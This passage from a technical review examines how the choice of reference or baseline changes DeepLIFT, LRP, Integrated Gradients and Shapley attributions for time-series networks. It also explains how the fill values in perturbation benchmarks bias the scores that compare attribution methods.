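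The results also depend on the data. On electrical-device data, min-zero space concentrated DeepLIFT's scores on fewer inputs, as Rezaei and Liu had expected, but the share of changed predictions fell from 100% to 67%. On hand-movement data, they had expected difference space to give the most concentrated scores, but a frequency space did. They leave the choice to someone who knows the data, so the user still has to decide what "nothing happened" looks like in a given series.

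## How far explanations move when the reference changes

To measure how sensitive an explanation is to the reference, one explains the same network on the same window twice, using a different reference each time, and compares the two lists of scores. With DeepLIFT, the second explanation needs only one more reference run and one more backward pass. But a literature search found no experiment that measures how far DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP or LRP scores move between different kinds of reference on heart recordings, brain recordings, sensor windows or forecasts from past readings. The closest evidence comes from Integrated Gradients, from methods that overwrite inputs and rerun the model, and from DeepLIFT on other kinds of data.

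### The total and its division

Summation-to-delta forces part of any change. Write φᵢ(r) for the score of input i against the reference r. For two references r and s,

Σ φᵢ(r) − Σ φᵢ(s) = f(s) − f(r).

The network that adds up pulse detectors outputs 0 for an all-zeros reference and 5 for a recording with a pulse at step 5. Switching the reference from zeros to that recording therefore lowers the sum of the scores by 5. DeepLIFT keeps the +5 at step 2 and assigns −5 to step 5.

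Individual scores can also change while their total stays the same. For the window (1, 3, 2), the single pulse detector's scores are (−0.67, 4, −1.33) with zeros as the reference and (0.67, 1.33, 0) with the window's mean. Both sets total 2, but with the mean, the middle reading's score is 2.67 lower and each neighbor's is 1.33 higher. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish the total from how it is split among the inputs. They add that in path methods such as Integrated Gradients, the split also depends on the path from the reference to the input.

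To separate the two effects in a window with hundreds of values, we can sum the gains and losses separately. The difference between the sums is the change in the total, and the smaller sum is how many points moved from some inputs to others. For the pulse detector, 2.67 points moved, more than the 2 points being explained. For the recording with a pulse at step 5, no points moved and the total fell by 5.

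This calculation can miss a change in which input contributes more. When the reference for the wear index changes from zero to usual running, temperature's score falls from 30 to 1 and vibration's from 20 to 12. Both scores fall, so no points move between the inputs, but vibration is now the larger contributor. Percentages of the total don't help either, because the total can be close to zero. With the hottest shift on record as the reference, the scores of −5 and +4 total −1, so they would become 500% and −400%.

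For DeepLIFT, each input's change has two sources, because a score is a multiplier times a distance:

φᵢ(r) − φᵢ(s) = mᵢ(r) × (sᵢ − rᵢ) + (xᵢ − sᵢ) × [mᵢ(r) − mᵢ(s)].

The term containing sᵢ − rᵢ comes from the change in distance, and the other from the change in the multiplier. Between zeros and the mean, the pulse detector's multipliers don't change, so the whole difference comes from the distances. Between the mean and the window with a dip, (3, 1, 2), the two terms cancel. For the first reading, they are −0.67 and +0.67. The formula also holds for Integrated Gradients if the multiplier is replaced by the average gradient along the line from the reference to the input, which helps explain some of the results below.

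The kind of change the user makes also matters. A user who replaces zeros with yesterday's readings is asking a new question, so the scores should be able to change. If the user only swaps 100 randomly drawn training windows for another 100, the question is the same, and any change in the scores is noise from the draw.

### Choosing a measure

How similar two explanations look depends heavily on the measure. The seven measures below compare the pulse detector's earlier scores against zeros with those against the mean. For the correlations and the cosine similarity, 1 means perfect agreement.

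| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, signed scores | The order from most positive to most negative | 1 |
| Ordinary correlation, signed scores | The scores' deviations from their own average | 0.92 |
| Cosine similarity | The proportions between the scores, with their signs | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation, absolute scores | The order by size | 0.5 |
| Top input | Which input has the largest absolute score | Same |
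| Sign changes | How many scores go from negative to positive or back | 1 of 3 |
| Points moved | Points that went from some inputs to others | 2.67 |

Changing the reference flips the sign of the first reading's score and shrinks the middle reading's score by two thirds, but the rank correlation of the signed scores shows neither change. The measure should therefore match the claim the user wants to make. To say "the peak mattered most", the user only has to check that the top input stays the same, but to say "low demand at 3 a.m. lowered the forecast by 400 MW", they also have to check that the sign and size of the score stay the same.

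Higgs and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared explanation methods. They derived attributions from the equations of a physical system in two versions, one for methods with an implicit reference and one for methods with an explicit reference. Except for LRP with the α1β0 rule, the absolute values of each method's attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching version and at 0.19 to 0.33 with the other. Agreement in sign fell much less, from a range of 0.90 to 1.00 to a range of 0.65 to 0.76. They excluded the smallest quarter of the derived values when comparing signs, because noise can easily flip the sign of a value near zero.

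Overlap measures also do not count near matches in time series. If one explanation marks 14:00 and another marks 14:01, the overlap of their top steps is zero, although an operator would treat them as the same finding. The same problem arises when two explanations mark different sensors that are mounted side by side.

Some papers measure how much a heatmap's benchmark score changes instead of comparing the heatmaps themselves. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) does this with 500 photographs. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black reference, 0.272 with the mean color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph, while the score for the paper's own method varied by only 0.032. But two quite different heatmaps can get the same score, so a small range doesn't show that the explanations agree.

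### References near the input and far from it

Mamalakis and colleagues used different references to explain one prediction of a climate network. The network received a map of the year's average temperature at 10,512 points and estimated the global temperature that results from outside influences such as greenhouse gases, without that year's natural swings. They trained it on simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The prediction they explained was 15.4 °C, for a simulated 2022.

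| Reference map | Output at reference | Total to explain | Where the scores were large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

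Because of summation-to-delta, the scores shrink when a realistic map replaces the zeros, and the zero reference needed a color scale five times as wide as the others. The spatial pattern also changed. The Himalayas contributed strongly with the 1850–1880 reference but only weakly with the zero reference, and many tropical regions that stood out with the zero reference disappeared with the other three.

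Distances from the reference probably explain much of this. A tropical point at 27 °C is 27 degrees from the zero map but perhaps only 1 degree from its own 1850–1880 average. A mountain region with an annual average near freezing is already close to the zero map. If the multipliers hardly change, as expected in a nearly linear network, these distances alone would move the high scores from the tropics toward the mountains when the 1850–1880 map replaces the zeros. Dividing each score by its distance from the reference would test this.

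A large distance from the reference did not always produce a large score, though. The 2025 map had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, but the heatmap did not highlight it. The polar regions had warmed most since 1850–1880, yet their scores were almost zero. Mamalakis and colleagues think the network had learned to ignore regions with large natural swings. The multiplier there would be close to zero, so the score stays small against any of these references.

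The references from the past and from the end of the century highlighted mostly the same regions but with opposite signs, because 2022 was warmer than the past reference and cooler than the end-of-century one. A rank correlation of the two explanations' absolute scores would presumably be high, but a correlation of their signed scores would be strongly negative. The pattern changed most with the zero map, which represents an Earth at 0 °C everywhere and resembles nothing in the training data.

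Mamalakis and colleagues used both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, and for any one reference the two methods produced almost identical heatmaps. Since Deep SHAP with a single reference amounts to DeepLIFT, this experiment is the closest thing to a test of DeepLIFT on a prediction of a continuous quantity. Comparing Integrated Gradients against zeros with Deep SHAP against 1850–1880 would have shown a large disagreement, caused by the different references rather than the methods.

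The evidence is still thin because it comes from one map and one network with 13 hidden neurons, compared by eye without a similarity score. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the two methods agreed because the network was simple and the task almost linear. The input is also a map of a single year, so the experiment can't show what happens to the scores along a window.

Higgs and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to forecasting. They trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a chaotic flow. The system's state is three numbers, x, y and z, which trace a butterfly shape over time, circling one lobe and then crossing to the other. Given one state, the network predicts the state 0.25 time units later almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999).

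Higgs and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to explain states all over the butterfly. When the reference was the mean state, which lies between the lobes, both lobes got roughly equal scores. They then used an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the reference for every explanation. Scores fell almost to zero near that state and grew toward the center and the right lobe, where the distances from it are largest. "Neither picture is wrong," they write, because the two sets of explanations answer different questions.

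The heatmaps add up the absolute scores for the three predicted numbers, so they can't show changes of sign, of which there should be many. A state on the left lobe usually has an x below the mean but above the far left edge, so xᵢ − rᵢ changes from negative to positive when the reference moves from the mean to that edge. The score for x then changes sign unless the average slope does too.

They also tried references very close to the input, computing Shapley values for each state against real states within a fixed distance of it. The results resembled a map of the network's gradients, with high scores for x and y in the region where the flow divides between the lobes. Against the mean state, y had been the most important input and x much less important. This difference makes sense because a network is nearly linear over a very short distance, so only its local slopes matter. Using very similar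 recordings as references therefore explains small departures from the current readings, not what produced the overall level.

These comparisons were also made by eye, and the network's input is three numbers from one moment, not a series. But the system can reach the left-lobe state, unlike the zero map in the climate experiment. Evidently, realistic references can also give very different explanations if they are far enough apart.

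### Time steps changed more than channels

Franz and colleagues tested references on real windows with many channels. A convolutional network received 1.5 seconds of air-pressure readings (150 steps) from each of 37 sensors on a model blade section. It had to distinguish six conditions of the supporting beam: undamaged, four depths of saw cut, and one with an added mass. They trained separate networks for two angles to the wind, 0° and 8°, and explained the networks' predictions with Integrated Gradients.

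The three references are easiest to compare if we split each window x into m + v, where m is the channel's mean over the window, repeated at every step, and v is the fluctuation around that mean. The references were zeros, v and m.

| Reference | Distance x − r | Range of summed scores per channel | Accuracy on the references, 0° / 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | m + v | About −2 to 2 | 16.7% / 16.7% |
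| Fluctuations only (v) | m | About −2 to 2 | 16.7% / 16.7% |
| Channel means only (m) | v | About −0.5 to 0.5 | 50.4% / 62.0% |

The last column gives the network's accuracy when Franz and colleagues fed it the references instead of the recordings. With six equally common classes, random guessing gives 16.7%. The zero reference necessarily gives the same accuracy, because the network assigns identical inputs to the same class.

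The heatmaps looked alike with zeros and with fluctuations as the reference. In the 0° example that Franz and colleagues show, sensors 14 to 16, near the front edge, dominated, and their scores came in bursts a few times per window. With channel means, sensors 13, 16 and 17 had the highest sums in the same example, and the scores were scattered over isolated time steps. Only sensor 16 stayed in the top three, but all five sensors are in the same part of the blade. Across the validation windows, the sensors near the front edge had the largest sums with every reference.

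Franz and colleagues attribute the scatter to the reference, because a physical process slow enough for their sensors to capture should last longer than a single step. The scatter can arise when m is the reference, because the distance in the table is then the fluctuation v, which changes sign whenever the signal crosses its mean. Two neighboring readings, one slightly above the mean and one slightly below, then get scores of opposite sign even if the network's slope is the same for both. When v is the reference, the distance is the constant m, so all variation along the channel comes from the slopes. The bursts in the 0° heatmap therefore reflect the network, at least when v is the reference. In the 8° heatmaps the scores hardly varied over time, which suggests nearly constant slopes.

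The same algebra explains why the heatmaps for zeros and v resembled each other. In a linear network, the scores against zeros equal the sum of the scores against v and against m. If the channel means are much larger than the fluctuations, the scores against m add little to this sum, so the scores against zeros and v are nearly the same. The convolutional network isn't linear, but its scores roughly followed this pattern.

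The sums against m may be smaller partly because the total is smaller. The network already gives the right class to about half of these references, so there is often less difference in output to explain. But the total can't be the whole reason. Franz and colleagues explain the probability of a class, so the scores for one window can't add up to more than 1 in absolute value, and channel sums of up to 2 must mostly cancel each other out.

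Franz and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on the differences in level between sensors. The heatmap against m can't show this because m already contains the channel means, so someone who looked only at that heatmap might conclude that the network relies on brief fluctuations. Their evidence comes from retraining. A new network that received only the 37 means reached 86.5% at 0° and 83.7% at 8°, while one that received only the fluctuations reached 47.4% and 34.8%. The original networks had reached 91.6% and 89.2% with the full recordings. Retraining shows which information the data contain, not which information the original networks used, but the original networks' 50% to 62% on means alone supports the same conclusion.

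Franz and colleagues read the time patterns from a small random selection of windows, because the windows start at arbitrary points of the vibration and averaging the heatmaps over all of them would have blurred the patterns. They calculated the channel sums from more than 1,000 windows for each angle.

### Zeros against an average series

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, 2026) tested a practical consequence of the reference. They use explanations to remove uninformative channels or time steps before training a large classifier. They first train Hydra, a fast classifier, and explain its decisions on a sample of the training series. They then average the scores for each channel, sort the channels by importance, and automatically cut the list at the bend in the sorted curve, beyond which further channels seem to add little.

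They compared an all-zeros reference with one they call Proto, which averages the series within each class and then averages the results across classes. Their two explanation methods replace inputs with reference values and record the change in output. Feature ablation replaces one channel or stretch of time at a time. Shapley value sampling makes the replacements in many random orders and averages the changes. Both need only the model's outputs, so they work with Hydra, which doesn't supply the gradients that Integrated Gradients needs.

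In one artificial dataset, 20 of 40 channels could contain the short waves that determined the class. In another, the waves could appear anywhere in the first 10,000 of 20,000 time steps. The table also gives the average accuracy of three large classifiers after training on the selected channels of four real datasets.

| Test | Method | Zeros | Average of class prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative channels selected, out of 20 | Feature ablation | 4 | 19 |
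| | Shapley value sampling | 2 | 9 |
| Informative time steps selected, out of 10,000 | Feature ablation | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| | Shapley value sampling | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy, real multichannel data | Feature ablation | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| | Shapley value sampling | 0.666 | 0.692 |

The jump from 4 to 19 selected channels may exaggerate how far the scores moved. Neither reference led to the selection of an uninformative channel. Both could have ranked all 20 informative channels at the top, with the sorted curve bending earlier for zeros. The number selected depends on how steeply the scores fall, and even a small change in their sizes can move the bend. The choice of reference still had a practical effect. In the channel test, the average accuracy of the large classifiers after feature ablation rose from 0.586 with zeros to 0.735 with the prototype average.

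The artificial data may also favor the prototype average. Every channel contains a slow wave, and the informative channels sometimes have a short, fast wave added to it. If the slow waves line up from one series to the next, the average keeps them and smooths away the fast ones, so overwriting a channel with the average removes only the part that determines the class. Overwriting it with zeros also removes the slow wave, giving the classifier a flat channel of a kind that never appeared in training. In real data, events rarely occur against such a regular background.

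On the real multichannel data, feature ablation did better with zeros than with the prototype average. Most of the difference comes from one dataset, recordings of people doing a military press, where the average over the three classifiers was 0.715 with zeros and 0.631 with the prototype average. Without this dataset, the overall gap shrinks from 0.024 to 0.004. Serramazza and colleagues note that the dataset is mean-centered, so zero probably already represents an average position, and the prototype average adds only a typical movement.

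For real single-channel recordings, mostly of whales, mosquitoes and city sounds, they report a big margin in favor of the prototype average over zeros. Their detailed results look much closer. Across the fourteen combinations of dataset and classifier that ran with both references, the prototype average is ahead in mean accuracy by 0.0015 with feature ablation and by 0.0075 with Shapley value sampling. In the remaining combination, the classifier ran out of memory on the longer stretches selected with zeros, so the two references can't be compared there.

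The reference clearly affected which inputs the methods selected, but neither reference was reliably better on real data. We also can't infer from these results how DeepLIFT would behave, because neither method uses multipliers. Feature ablation measures one replacement at a time, so its scores, unlike DeepLIFT's, need not add up to f(x) − f(r).

### Drawing the reference sample again

The comparisons so far were between different kinds of reference. When a user averages over randomly drawn windows, drawing new windows in the same way also changes the scores.

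*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* measures how much explanations change with the reference, using windows of hospital monitoring data. The paper's system explains its warnings with Shapley values relative to a sample of training windows. The paper compares the five most important features across ten such samples at each of five sizes. The average overlap was 0.776 with 25 windows, 0.869 with 100 and about 0.882 with 200, then fell at 500. If an overlap of 1 means that all five features agree, two samples of 100 windows share a little over four of the five on average.

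Explanations are unstable with small samples partly because events are rare. Only 4.4% of the training windows contain an event, so a sample of 25 contains about one on average, and roughly a third of samples that size contain none. A sample of 100 contains four or five on average, but two or seven would not be unusual. Each event window changes the average output at the references and adds a quite different reference to compare the inputs with.

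The standard error s/√K shrinks steadily as the number of references K grows, so it can't explain the drop at K = 500. With ten draws, the drop could still be due to chance, and some ways of estimating Shapley values also add random noise.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) ran a similar test on deep networks with MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. Scores and rankings varied between random background samples, but less as the samples grew. The most and least important variables kept their ranks better than those in the middle, perhaps because variables in the middle often have similar scores and a little noise is enough to swap them. A top-five list can therefore look stable while the order of the next twenty variables changes with each sample.

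The mix of classes in the reference sample affects the scores separately from sampling noise. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) argues that Deep SHAP in clinical work should use a reference sample with equal numbers from each class. Suppose a network's average output is 0.03 for ordinary windows and 0.60 for windows with an event. The mean output is then about 0.055 for a random sample with 4.4% events and 0.315 for a balanced sample. If the network outputs 0.70 for a patient, the scores add up to about 0.645 against the random sample and 0.385 against the balanced one. Drawing more windows makes both totals more precise but doesn't bring them closer together.

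The developers of the hospital system keep the random sample, which compares the patient mostly with people who are not having an event. They call this defensible for a bedside explanation, but withdraw their earlier description of the sample as "representative".

Drawing references separately from each group keeps the mix of groups constant, which removes one source of noise. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* does this with Deep SHAP on DNA. It explains the same 1,000 sequences with three reference sets, each containing 96 sequences that cover six design types and four levels of activity. For a load forecaster, the groups could be seasons and hours of the day.

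### Tests of DeepLIFT and LRP

The experiments that vary DeepLIFT's own reference use data without a time order. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) explains each loan applicant's predicted risk many times, with a new reference each time, and measures how much the attribution scores vary. The references were random, loosely constrained or tightly constrained. Tight constraints reduced the variation for both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. Some of that reduction follows from the formula, since references that are close together produce similar distances from the input. With random references, the two methods varied about equally, which suggests that DeepLIFT is no more stable than Integrated Gradients when the references are arbitrary.

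With artificial data, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) found attributions "extremely sensitive" to the reference. The paper groups inputs that have similar explanations, and for DeepLIFT both the groups and the importance of the features changed greatly with the reference. The data had no natural reference, so this is close to a worst case. If a time-series user groups machines by the reasons for their alarms, changing the reference might likewise move machines between groups.

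*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) compared zeros with the average input as DeepLIFT references on simulated data. It found that a feature with a large score against one reference can be less relevant, or even irrelevant, against another. For example, suppose a channel averages 20 and the model multiplies it by 0.1. Its scores average 2 against zeros and 0 against the mean. Ranking channels by average score would then put this one high with zeros and at the very bottom with the mean.

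Two studies of brain recordings come close to a direct test on time series. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used Captum's averaged version of DeepLIFT with 40 random training samples as references, and warns that the scores may depend on which samples are chosen. It drew a new set for each round of cross-validation, but each round also trains a new network on a different part of the data and tests it on the rest, so differences between rounds don't isolate the effect of the references. It also averaged absolute scores over time and over people, which hides changes in sign and timing.

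In *Compensated Integrated Gradients to Reliably Interpret EEG Classification*, Tachikawa, Kawai and colleagues (2018) tried to remove the dependence on the reference instead of measuring it. They compute Integrated Gradients from an arbitrary reference, then correct the scores with sampled Shapley values. They describe the method as needing no reference, but the value that replaces absent inputs in the Shapley calculation can act as one, even if the user never sees it.

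In the pulse detector, shifting the data can change LRP scores as much as changing the reference changes DeepLIFT scores. Subtracting the window's mean from (1, 3, 2) changed the LRP-0 scores from (−1, 6, −2) to (1, 2, 0). These two sets of scores are 1.5 times the DeepLIFT scores against zeros and against the mean, respectively, so their cosine similarity is again 0.77 and the first reading again changes sign.

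Higgs and colleagues compared propagation rules on 500 states of the Lorenz system, computing nine scores for each state, one per input-output pair. For absolute scores, the correlation with gradient × input was 0.90 under LRP-ε and 0.50 under α1β0. The gap between the two rules was smaller for signed scores. In the α1β0 heatmaps they show, that rule applies to only one layer, and the ε rule applies to the rest. Because α1β0 changes the implicit reference and also discards negative contributions, we can't tell from these correlations how much of the change comes from the reference.

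## What benchmark scores say about the reference

Researchers have scored DeepLIFT and LRP against other attribution methods in several time-series benchmarks, usually with a perturbation test. The test needs its own reference, so the score depends on that reference as well as the one used for the explanation. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show that the explanation's reference was a good choice.

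### The fill value is a reference

A perturbation test overwrites the inputs that an attribution ranks as most important and measures how far the prediction changes. A typical test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a window and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Compute the attributions and sort the time steps from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Overwrite the top-ranked steps with another value, the fill value.
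4. Run the network on the altered window and record the probability again.
5. Overwrite more steps, repeat, and average the results over many windows.

The faster the probability falls, the better the ranking scores.

A network can't run on a window with missing steps, so the tester has to pick a value to fill them. The options are much the same as those for DeepLIFT's reference. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, for example, uses a constant or Gaussian noise, based either on the readings at that time step or on the whole dataset.

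Once the test has overwritten every step, the window has become a fill series v, and the output has fallen by f(x) − f(v). This is exactly the total that DeepLIFT would divide if v were its reference. In a linear model, the match extends to the individual inputs. Overwriting a set S of inputs lowers the output by

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − vᵢ), summed over all i in S,

which is the sum of their attributions against v. The output therefore falls fastest if we rank the inputs by their attributions against v.

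The linear wear index, which is 50 at the current reading, is an example of how this affects a comparison. Temperature ranks first when the reference is zeros, with 30 points to vibration's 20, but vibration ranks first when the reference is usual running, with 12 points to temperature's 1. The table gives the index after the test overwrites the top-ranked input.

| Fill value | Ranking against zeros | Ranking against usual running | Better score |
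|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 20 | 30 | Zeros |
| Usual running | 49 | 38 | Usual running |

Each ranking scores higher when the fill value equals its own reference, although both sets of attributions are correct. This holds less strictly in a neural network, because overwriting some time steps changes how the network responds to the others, but zero filling may still favor attributions computed against zeros. If the fill equals the reference, the test can check how well a method explains the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for that reference. The test can't show which of two references is better, because changing the fill can change which one scores higher.

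*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) standardizes the data and uses zeros as both the reference and the fill. One of its tests starts with an all-zeros series and restores the actual readings, most important first, until the network's predictions agree with the original ones. On FordA, a set of recordings from a car subsystem, feature ablation needed 44% of the readings to reach 90% agreement, and Integrated Gradients needed 70%. Feature ablation closely resembles the test because it also overwrites inputs, but Integrated Gradients still needed fewer readings on two other datasets. The benchmark doesn't include DeepLIFT, and its results can't show whether zeros were a good reference because the test never compares them with another reference.

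### DeepLIFT's 0.48 and 0.00

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) brought the perturbation test to time series in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*. Nine of their ten datasets came from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification, and the tenth contained heartbeats. They trained a small convolutional network and an LSTM on each dataset, then overwrote the time steps whose scores exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, and measured the change in accuracy.

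They overwrote time steps in four ways. "Zero" sets the step to zero, and "inverse" subtracts its value from the maximum. "Swap" reverses a short stretch that starts at the step, and "mean" replaces that stretch with its average. The table shows the normalized change in accuracy, averaged over the datasets, and includes the result for a random ranking.

| Network | Ranking | Zero | Inverse | Swap | Mean |
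|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| | LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | DeepLIFT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | LRP | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| | Random | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DeepLIFT scored 0.48 for convolutional networks with zero filling, the best result of the five methods. The paper doesn't state DeepLIFT's reference or LRP's propagation rule, so a reader can't tell how much either affected the results. If the reference was zero, the default in most software, the zero filling may have helped DeepLIFT. The table shows little sign of this, since DeepLIFT's lead over the random ranking is only slightly larger with zeros (0.31) than with means (0.29). But the archive's series usually have a mean of zero, so the mean of a stretch may often be close to zero too, and the two fills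 may be too similar to reveal an advantage.

The 0.00 for LSTMs is harder to explain by the reference. Even the random ranking changed their accuracy by 0.13 with zero filling, so a bad ranking caused by the reference should also have changed it somewhat. DeepLIFT may have given every step the same score, in which case no step would exceed the threshold and the test would leave the series unchanged. DeepLIFT's trouble with gates, which Ancona and colleagues had reported two years earlier, could also be the cause. Schlegel and colleagues call the LSTM results "somewhat unexpected" and do not identify a cause.

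In the inverse column, the random ranking did as well as DeepLIFT and better than LRP for convolutional networks. Inverse filling evidently harmed the predictions wherever the test applied it, so a fall in accuracy in this column doesn't show that the ranking was right.

### When overwriting creates an event

A fill value can damage a prediction by adding a pattern to the series. The network that adds up pulse detectors outputs 5 for the window (10, 13, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10) because of the pulse at step 2. Overwriting this pulse with zero raises the output to 9 instead of lowering it, because step 3 now stands far above the zero next to it. Overwriting step 5, which has no pulse, with zero raises the output to 23. With a fill of 10, the output falls to 0 when we overwrite the pulse and stays at 5 when we overwrite step 5.

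*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) reports an extreme case from its own experiments. With an unsuitable fill, the probability of the predicted class dropped from 1 to 0 after very little overwriting, whether or not the overwritten steps were relevant. In that case, a test that overwrites only the top-ranked steps would give almost any attribution an excellent score.

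Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, had already argued that the usual score misleads on time series unless the test also covers the steps with low relevance. The remedy is to run the test twice, once starting with the most important steps and once with the least important. The degradation score averages the gap between the two curves over m rounds of overwriting:

DS = (1/m) Σ [p(least important first) − p(most important first)],

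where p is the probability of the class after each round. If the fill ruins every window equally, the gap is zero and the ranking gets no credit. The 2022 paper adds the Perturbation Effect Size, which measures how consistently a method separates important from unimportant steps across a dataset.

This removes the unearned credit but not the dependence on the reference. For the wear index, where degradation scores are in points instead of probabilities, the ranking against zeros scores +5 when the fill is zeros and −5.5 when it is usual running. The ranking against usual running scores −5 and +5.5 with the same fills. The negative scores here show only that the attribution and the test used different references, although a negative score is normally taken as evidence that a method ranks inputs backward.

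### Testing with many fills

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, varied the fill much more widely, testing seven methods, including DeepLIFT and its averaged version, with 16 fills on three datasets. They counted how many series changed class. On FordA, the most effective fill was an unusually low value written over a whole stretch. With that fill, plain gradients ranked first, changing the class of 2,088 of the 3,601 series. With zeros, occlusion ranked first. Occlusion itself overwrites stretches of the series with a fixed value, so if that value was also zero, the method and the test performed nearly the same operation. Schlegel and Keim don't state the references for DeepLIFT or the other methods, so we can't tell from the changing ranks which reference worked best.

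Šimić and colleagues also conclude that one fill is not enough to compare methods. Their 2022 study covered two network architectures, nine attribution methods and eight fills, and their 2025 study extended this to five architectures, twelve methods and 23 fills. The main experiments used five datasets: one imbalanced anomaly-detection task, two balanced tasks with two classes, and two with several classes. The choice of fill affected the results substantially, and more than the number of neighboring steps overwritten at once. No fill or attribution method was best for every network and dataset.

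Šimić and colleagues therefore combine several fills, weighting each by how well it suits the dataset and network. They score each method on how far it separates important from unimportant steps and how consistently it does so. Combining fills keeps one bad fill from ruining a comparison of methods, but a comparison of references still depends on which fills are included. If most of them resemble an average series, the test will tend to favor attributions computed with an average series as the reference, just as DeepLIFT scores averaged over a set of references depend on that set.

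### Training the network on the fill

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, tried to keep the altered windows from being off-distribution. They filled the windows with random noise and added the same noise during training, in blocks of up to seven steps covering as much as 80% of a series, so the network had seen damaged series before the test. Šimić and colleagues object that this doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing network and can't retrain it.

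The benchmark covers six methods, three kinds of network and three datasets: a synthetic one, FordA, and heartbeat recordings in which the network has to detect a conduction fault. Turbé and colleagues used the mean of the samples at each time step as DeepLIFT's reference, and 50 random recordings from the test set for the averaged version. Both versions come from Captum and use the Rescale rule, so the difference between them is a small comparison of references. However, the study wasn't designed to compare references, and it reports no results for other references or for a new draw of 50.

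The table gives the area under the curve of the relative fall in probability, starting with the most important steps. Higher is better.

| Network | Data | Random ranking | DeepLIFT, mean series | DeepLIFT, 50 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Synthetic | 0.302 | 0.381 | 0.439 |
| | FordA | 0.181 | 0.248 | 0.296 |
| | Heartbeats | 0.088 | 0.165 | 0.156 |
| Convolutional | Synthetic | 0.312 | 0.626 | 0.717 |
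| | FordA | 0.214 | 0.483 | 0.487 |
| | Heartbeats | 0.047 | 0.280 | 0.465 |
| Transformer | Synthetic | 0.407 | 0.652 | 0.800 |
| | FordA | 0.248 | 0.309 | 0.330 |
| | Heartbeats | 0.156 | 0.441 | 0.539 |

The 50 recordings scored better as a reference in eight of the nine cases, most clearly for the convolutional network on heartbeats. Both references differ from the noise that the test writes into the series, so neither has the obvious advantage of matching it. This is the best evidence from these benchmarks that the reference can change DeepLIFT's score on time series. But some of the gaps are tiny, and another 50 recordings might reverse them.

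The test also doesn't detect a weakness of recorded references, because it overwrites only steps with positive scores. In the earlier example with five recordings of a pulse, averaging gave the actual pulse a score of +3.33 and spread negative scores over four steps where the input was empty. The test would overwrite the pulse but not the other four steps, so their misleading scores wouldn't affect the result. The reference can also change a score's sign, and therefore which steps the test overwrites. For the window (1, 3, 2) and the single pulse detector, the test overwrites only the peak when the reference is zeros, but overwrites both the peak and the first reading when the reference is the window's mean.

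Two attribution methods can also get the same score even if they use the reference differently. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of heartbeat classifiers, overwriting 30% of the input reduced the AUROC to about 0.65 for averaged DeepLIFT, gradient × input and plain gradients. The AUROC measures how well a classifier separates classes, and 0.5 is chance. Gradient × input measures the input from zero, while plain gradients use no reference.

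### Scores that differ by class

An average over all windows can also hide a difference between the classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion but not DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP or LRP. They used two convolutional architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime, and four UCR archive datasets. For each dataset they explained 300 series per class and overwrote up to half of each series, first with six kinds of fill and then with nine constants from −2 to 2. They varied the fill but not the attribution methods' references, and they don't state what those references were.

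The same attributions could score as good or bad depending on the fill. For Integrated Gradients applied to a ResNet on Wafer, a set of sensor recordings from chip manufacturing, the degradation score was 0.198 when the fill was an average of nearby readings, 0.064 with zeros and −0.105 with Gaussian noise.

Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the overall degradation score to expose differences between classes. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores. If both classes have the same number of series, the adjusted score equals the lower class average. For Integrated Gradients and InceptionTime on FordA with zero filling, the overall score was 0.173 and the adjusted score was 0.000, so one class averaged about 0.35 and the other about 0.

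They attribute such gaps to what the network has learned to associate with the fill. Suppose the network assigns a featureless series to class 0. Overwriting parts of a class 1 window with zeros then pushes the prediction toward class 0, so the test can distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. But a class 0 window stays in class 0 whichever steps are overwritten, so the score is close to zero even if the ranking is perfect.

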